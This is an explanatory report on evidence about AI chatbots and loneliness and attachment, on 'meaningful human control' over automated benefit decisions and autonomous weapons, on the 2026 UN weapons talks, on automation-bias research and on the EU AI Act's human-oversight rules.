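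By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone had a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, but they had chosen how long to talk. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people with a voice chatbot seemed to do better than those who typed. That adjustment weakens the comparison because the voices made people talk for longer, so people who spoke for six minutes may differ from people who typed for six minutes.

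In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal calculations of an open-weight model to vary how strongly a chatbot encouraged friendship with its user. They produced five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks.

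- People with the warmer versions were more upset when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more interested in having an AI companion in future, also by about 6 points.
- The warmer versions began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, but this had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation.
- Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The warmer versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people.
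- Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, since the warmest put people off. The companies' own models from 2025 were typically a little less warm than that. The trial is good evidence that design can create attachment, but it can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because all of them had one. The researchers did compare them with 1,506 people who had a single conversation, but didn't assign people to that group at random.

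Attachment to an AI companion needn't mean addiction. In a three-week trial with 183 people, some talked to an AI companion every day and the others played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks afterwards.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closest to testing life without AI. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell in the two-week group by about a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group. In a line of 100 people ordered by loneliness, this would move someone in the middle about four places. The two-week group also saw more people in person and didn't work any less.

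Most of these people (84%) used AI mainly to get things done, not as a friend. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. Even a chatbot that only answers questions can therefore take away small reasons to talk to somebody. The effect on loneliness was the same however long people normally used AI each day, which is a reason for caution about the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

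The participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better. They were also people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 86% of the two-week group finished the main study, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If contented people in the one-day group were the most likely to drop out, the results would overstate the loneliness associated with AI use.

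### How people see themselves

Zhao and colleagues also found that two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, those who had gone without it for longer reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, which roughly means feeling that what they do is their own choice. Each difference was about 0.18 standard deviations.

This is the section's most direct experimental evidence that everyday AI use affects people's sense of agency, but it is fragile. Neither difference was significant at the end of the two weeks, and only about three-quarters of the two-week group and two-thirds of the one-day group answered the follow-up. The differences may also reflect people's pride in having managed without AI for two weeks, rather than any effect AI had on them before. People can also feel fully in charge of a decision that a chatbot persuaded them to make.

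Researchers have better evidence about how people see AI. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warmer chatbot made people see it as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points out of 100. It also made them about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, though most still thought it wasn't. Freire and colleagues argue that seeing machines as human can lead people to see humans as machines. For example, someone might come to think of her sadness as a fault to correct, and stop asking whether she has something to be sad about. This idea is plausible and testable, but Freire and colleagues haven't tested it.

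To test whether chatbots change how people understand themselves, researchers could ask people facing a big decision to write down what matters to them. They would then randomly assign each person to discuss the decision with a chatbot, discuss it with a friend, or think about it alone. Six months later, everyone would explain their decision without help. If the chatbot had changed how people understood themselves, their explanations should have moved towards its wording and reasons, and perhaps towards one another's. The researchers would then show the chatbot users their old conversations and ask whether they were happy with how they had reached their view. Some might conclude that the chatbot had only helped them say what they already felt.

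## Whether a person in charge can exercise real control

Even if Dana knows her own mind, other people's AI can still make decisions about her. Suppose that after resigning she applies for unemployment benefit. In many places, people who leave a job voluntarily get nothing unless they had a good reason, such as harassment. The benefits office has an AI system that reads her resignation letter and a form from her employer, then recommends refusing her claim. A clerk named Priya has about two minutes for the case and clicks to approve the recommendation. Officially, a human made the decision, but it isn't obvious that Priya controlled it.

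### From the fire button to the benefits office

Diplomats have argued for over a decade about a version of Priya's job in which the decisions can kill. In 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons. UN guidance quoted in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where a person presses a fire button because a computer tells him to, without understanding what he is firing at. Article 36 later explained that such a person does not have control in any sense worth protecting.

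The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will on which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Their account has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
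- **Tracing.** Its actions can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do, and who accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

One way to test for tracking is to change the reasons and see whether the outcome changes. If Dana sent in a doctor's letter saying that bullying at work had made her ill, the law would count it in her favour. The system would still recommend refusal, because it reads only the employer's form and the resignation letter, which her email agent had written politely and without mentioning any complaint. Priya could make up for this by reading the doctor's letter herself, because the condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the people, but with two minutes per case she probably won't.

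Tracing also fails, because no one involved knows both the law and the system well. Priya knows the law on good reasons for leaving but not which documents the system reads or how often it is wrong. The supplier's engineers know how the system works but not the law. The manager who bought it to clear a backlog knows a little of each. If nobody understands enough to answer for the refusal, it can't be traced to anyone in the required sense, even though Priya's name is on it. She would take the blame for a system she could hardly influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

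On this account, a person doesn't have to approve every decision. A program that pays the same child allowance to every parent on the birth register could meet both conditions without a clerk, as long as someone who understands the program is accountable for it. Adding a clerk to a system that doesn't respond to good reasons may meet neither condition.

The account is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. Parliament wanted bullied workers to receive benefit, but the minister may want to cut spending, and a system could perfectly track the minister's reasons rather than Parliament's. The account also leaves open how much a person has to understand about a model whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. For a benefits office, it might be enough for someone to know which evidence the system uses and how often it errs on each type of case.

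### Where the weapons talks stand

The same two conditions apply to a commander. If he sends a drone to attack tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes, he can predict fairly well what it will do. If it searches a town all day, soldiers may surrender or a school may open, and both he and the drone may fail to account for this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has therefore proposed limits on the targets, area and duration of autonomous weapons, along with human supervision. Under such limits, a commander would exercise much of his control before launch.

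Governments negotiate about this in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. UNODA's *Final report* (2025) records that one of the treaty's review conferences set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the group received its first three-year mandate, with a report due at the end of 2026, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. That year Guterres called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons operating without human control and regulate the others.

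The talks on lethal autonomous weapons seemed to be making some progress this autumn. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's remarks to a later meeting. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) describes the report's definition of these weapons as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

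The review conference began on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak and that delegates had to meet informally all week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, traces how the wording of the proposed mandate weakened.

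| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| October draft | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3.30 a.m., and final | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

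The experts now have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Russia had objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The convention works by consensus, so any member can still prevent the text from becoming binding.

*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Russia's argument has some merit, because those laws already require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. Supporters of a treaty reply that the drafters of those laws assumed a person would make each judgement. A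 commander can't easily assess whether an attack is proportionate if he doesn't know when or where it will take place.

Military pressure also works against a treaty. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is more useful. Compliance with a ban would also be hard to check, because a supervised drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Activists say autonomous drones have already chosen and struck targets in a few places but are not yet widely used (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

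ABC News describes Guterres's deadline as one for starting negotiations, and states have missed that deadline too. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

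Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. A group of states did this for cluster munitions in 2008, through the Oslo Process. Rauf thinks whether this happens again depends on how the next two years go and whether the majority has the will to act. The United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions treaty and would presumably stay out of this one too. A treaty without them could still make such weapons less acceptable and harder to sell, but it wouldn't put a human in control of the arsenals that worry people most.

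### One problem, two debates

Resolution 79/325, which created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, restricts both to non-military uses of AI. The Panel's scientists can therefore report that people struggle to supervise AI agents, but assessing what this means for drones is outside their remit. Diplomats in Geneva discuss weapons separately, with their own experts and vocabulary. A 2025 background paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The US Defense Department's policy uses "judgement", which is a weaker requirement than "control" because a commander can exercise judgement in launching a weapon that he can no longer stop.

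The Security Council can discuss both military and civilian AI. The Arms Control Association reports that it debated military AI in September 2025, when Guterres said that people must always keep authority over life-and-death decisions. Pakistan's defence minister told the same meeting that autonomous weapons had been used in that year's conflict with India, the first such use between nuclear powers. The next day, the General Assembly's dialogue left out military AI. Three days after the Geneva conference ended, the ICRC's president argued to the Council that no weapon or technology should take the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

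The separation is practical, since governments are more secretive about weapons than about welfare offices, and some would probably not have accepted a scientific panel that could examine their armed forces. But a language model that summarises Priya's cases could also summarise intelligence reports, and an officer who has two minutes to approve a target faces some of the same difficulties as Priya. Diplomats can read the Panel's reports, but they won't find an assessment of the weapons they are discussing.

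### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Psychologists had studied those difficulties long before chatbots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that told them when to act. Six times, the aid failed to mention something the gauges showed. In those cases, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, while students with only the gauges did so 97% of the time. When the aid gave an instruction the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

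Experienced professionals make mistakes similar to those students make. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten X-rays but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
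|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the classifications right when the suggestion was wrong. A 30% error rate in suggestions is much higher than most offices would accept. Better systems make fewer mistakes, which could make each mistake harder to notice. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people searching for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

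Chatbots often support their wrong answers with fluent explanations. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in three experiments, with a chatbot they could consult. The researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even after its errors. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their performance, but the chatbot's wrong answers still misled them. The puzzles have tempting wrong answers, so they may exaggerate how often people would be fooled at work. The experiments may also understate the problem, because participants had time to check the answers and no long queue of puzzles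 to get through.

These experiments show that people often miss a machine's errors, but not whether people and AI do better together than apart. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this through a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options, as Priya's does.

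Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who knew a lot about birds could apparently tell when to ignore the AI, while people judging reviews, who did little better than chance, overruled it at the wrong times. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

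AI has improved much since 2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews. If accuracy were the human reviewer's only purpose, this could be an argument for removing the reviewer. But Dana may also want someone who can hear her reasons and answer for the decision, and Weizenbaum would have agreed with her even if the machine were right more often.

Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. According to the state's later review, 85% of the 40,195 accusations that the system made alone were wrong. Even among the 22,589 accusations in which staff had some involvement, 44%, or roughly 10,000, were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the figures don't prove that staff involvement lowered the error rate.

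Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that people can do this, and that the policies can make matters worse. An agency that would hesitate to use an unreliable system may go ahead if a clerk has to approve each result, and then blame the clerk when things go wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their proposed oversight works, with public review before they start.

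That puts the burden of proof in the right place, but an agency also has to justify what it was doing before. Human clerks make mistakes and can be prejudiced, and a backlog leaves people without money. If Green's standard applied only to the algorithm, an office could keep a worse procedure that nobody had tested.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose the system at Priya's office makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong. If Priya catches half of the errors, 10 people still receive the wrong decision. She will also occasionally change a correct decision. In the table, she is assumed to do this in 5 of the 980 correct cases, or about 0.5%.

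| Share of errors Priya catches | Errors corrected | Correct decisions she spoils | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 80% | 16 | 5 | 9 |

In the first row, her review leaves slightly more wrong decisions than the system would have made without her. This can happen even if she is careful, because the system makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, and mistakenly overturning a small share of the correct ones is enough to cancel out the errors she catches.

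The severity of errors matters as well as their number. Refusing benefit to someone who can't pay her rent is usually a worse mistake than paying someone who doesn't qualify. If the four errors that Priya corrects are wrongful refusals and the five she adds are small overpayments, her review may be worth having.

At two minutes a case, Priya spends about 33 hours on the thousand decisions. If she catches only 20% of the 20 errors at that pace, she corrects 4. In the same time, she could spend 20 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful cases. If those included 12 of the errors and she caught three-quarters of them, she would correct 9. The Panel's advice to concentrate on uncertain cases and those that call for judgement follows this logic, but it works only if the office can tell which cases are doubtful. The system may be wrong about Dana without showing any uncertainty, because it never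 received the doctor's letter, so Priya should also check a random sample of the remaining cases.

### Where oversight has worked

The best real-world evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the algorithm should have shown, and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it.

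These workers had two advantages that Priya lacks. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence besides the score, and they had done the job before the algorithm arrived. A benefits office could provide similar evidence by giving Priya the whole file and enough time to read it. Experience of working without the algorithm will be harder to maintain as experienced clerks retire, for the same reason that Bainbridge worried about plant operators.

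Breast screening offers stronger evidence that a well-designed division of work can succeed. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which AI first scored each scan for risk. Most low-risk scans then went to one radiologist, and high-risk scans went to two. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group, and reduced readings by 44% without a significant rise in false alarms.

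So radiologists did badly with AI in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment but do well with it under other conditions. The Swedish radiologists worked with a system that was usually right, and their clinics directed more of the radiologists' attention to where it was most needed. But the trial measured how well radiologists and AI performed together, so we can't tell from it how often a radiologist noticed that the AI was wrong.

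Airports measure this directly. Many X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, then tell the screener that it was a test. The airport learns what share of threats each screener catches, and screeners see threats often enough to stay alert. A benefits office could similarly add invented cases with known errors to Priya's queue. If she missed most of them, the office would find out before her mistakes left anyone unable to pay rent.

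### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed general law on human oversight. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Another article requires the offices that use them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

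These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as Priya's, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It did so partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Europe also separates the two debates.

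Until then, Dana has some protection from EU data protection law, which limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. European data protection authorities say in official guidance that a token human gesture doesn't count as involvement, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Priya has the authority, but she had only two minutes and half the evidence, so Dana could reasonably argue that Priya's approval was token.

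Article 14 partly supplies the measurable requirement that the UN Panel found missing. It lists what an overseer must be able to do but gives hardly any numbers. The right-hand column below gives a possible way for an inspector to test each ability in Priya's office.

| What the overseer must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do | Ask Priya which documents it reads and where it most often fails |
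| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Count how many planted errors she catches |
| Interpret its output correctly | Ask her what a risk score of 70 means |
| Disregard or reverse its output | Check how often she does so, and whether her manager penalises her for the delay |
| Stop the system | Time how long it takes after she reports a serious fault |

The gap is clearest in the second requirement, which is awareness of automation bias. Skitka and colleagues' research gives little reason to think that being aware of the bias prevents it. An office could train Priya, record her attendance and still not know whether she catches errors.

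When an AI system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 bars anyone from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person misses half of the false matches, independently of the other, a quarter get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score may well make the same mistake, so the second person could catch far fewer false matches than if their errors were independent.

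A fixed pass mark would also have problems. An 80% catch rate might be too low for deciding whether to take a child from her parents and needlessly expensive for sorting library fines. Under Article 14, oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which is a good reason not to write a single number into the law. Each office could still set a standard for its own decisions and publish the results.

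The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recommends tracking how systems behave with real users and tasks after release, and notes that providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents. A reporting duty works best for dramatic failures. A clerk who approves one wrongful refusal a week may never cause a serious incident, and many of the people she refuses won't appeal. Regular tests with planted errors would reveal the pattern, and Dana could cite the results in her appeal. If Priya's office had found that Priya caught only one error in five, her review of the refusal would count for very little.
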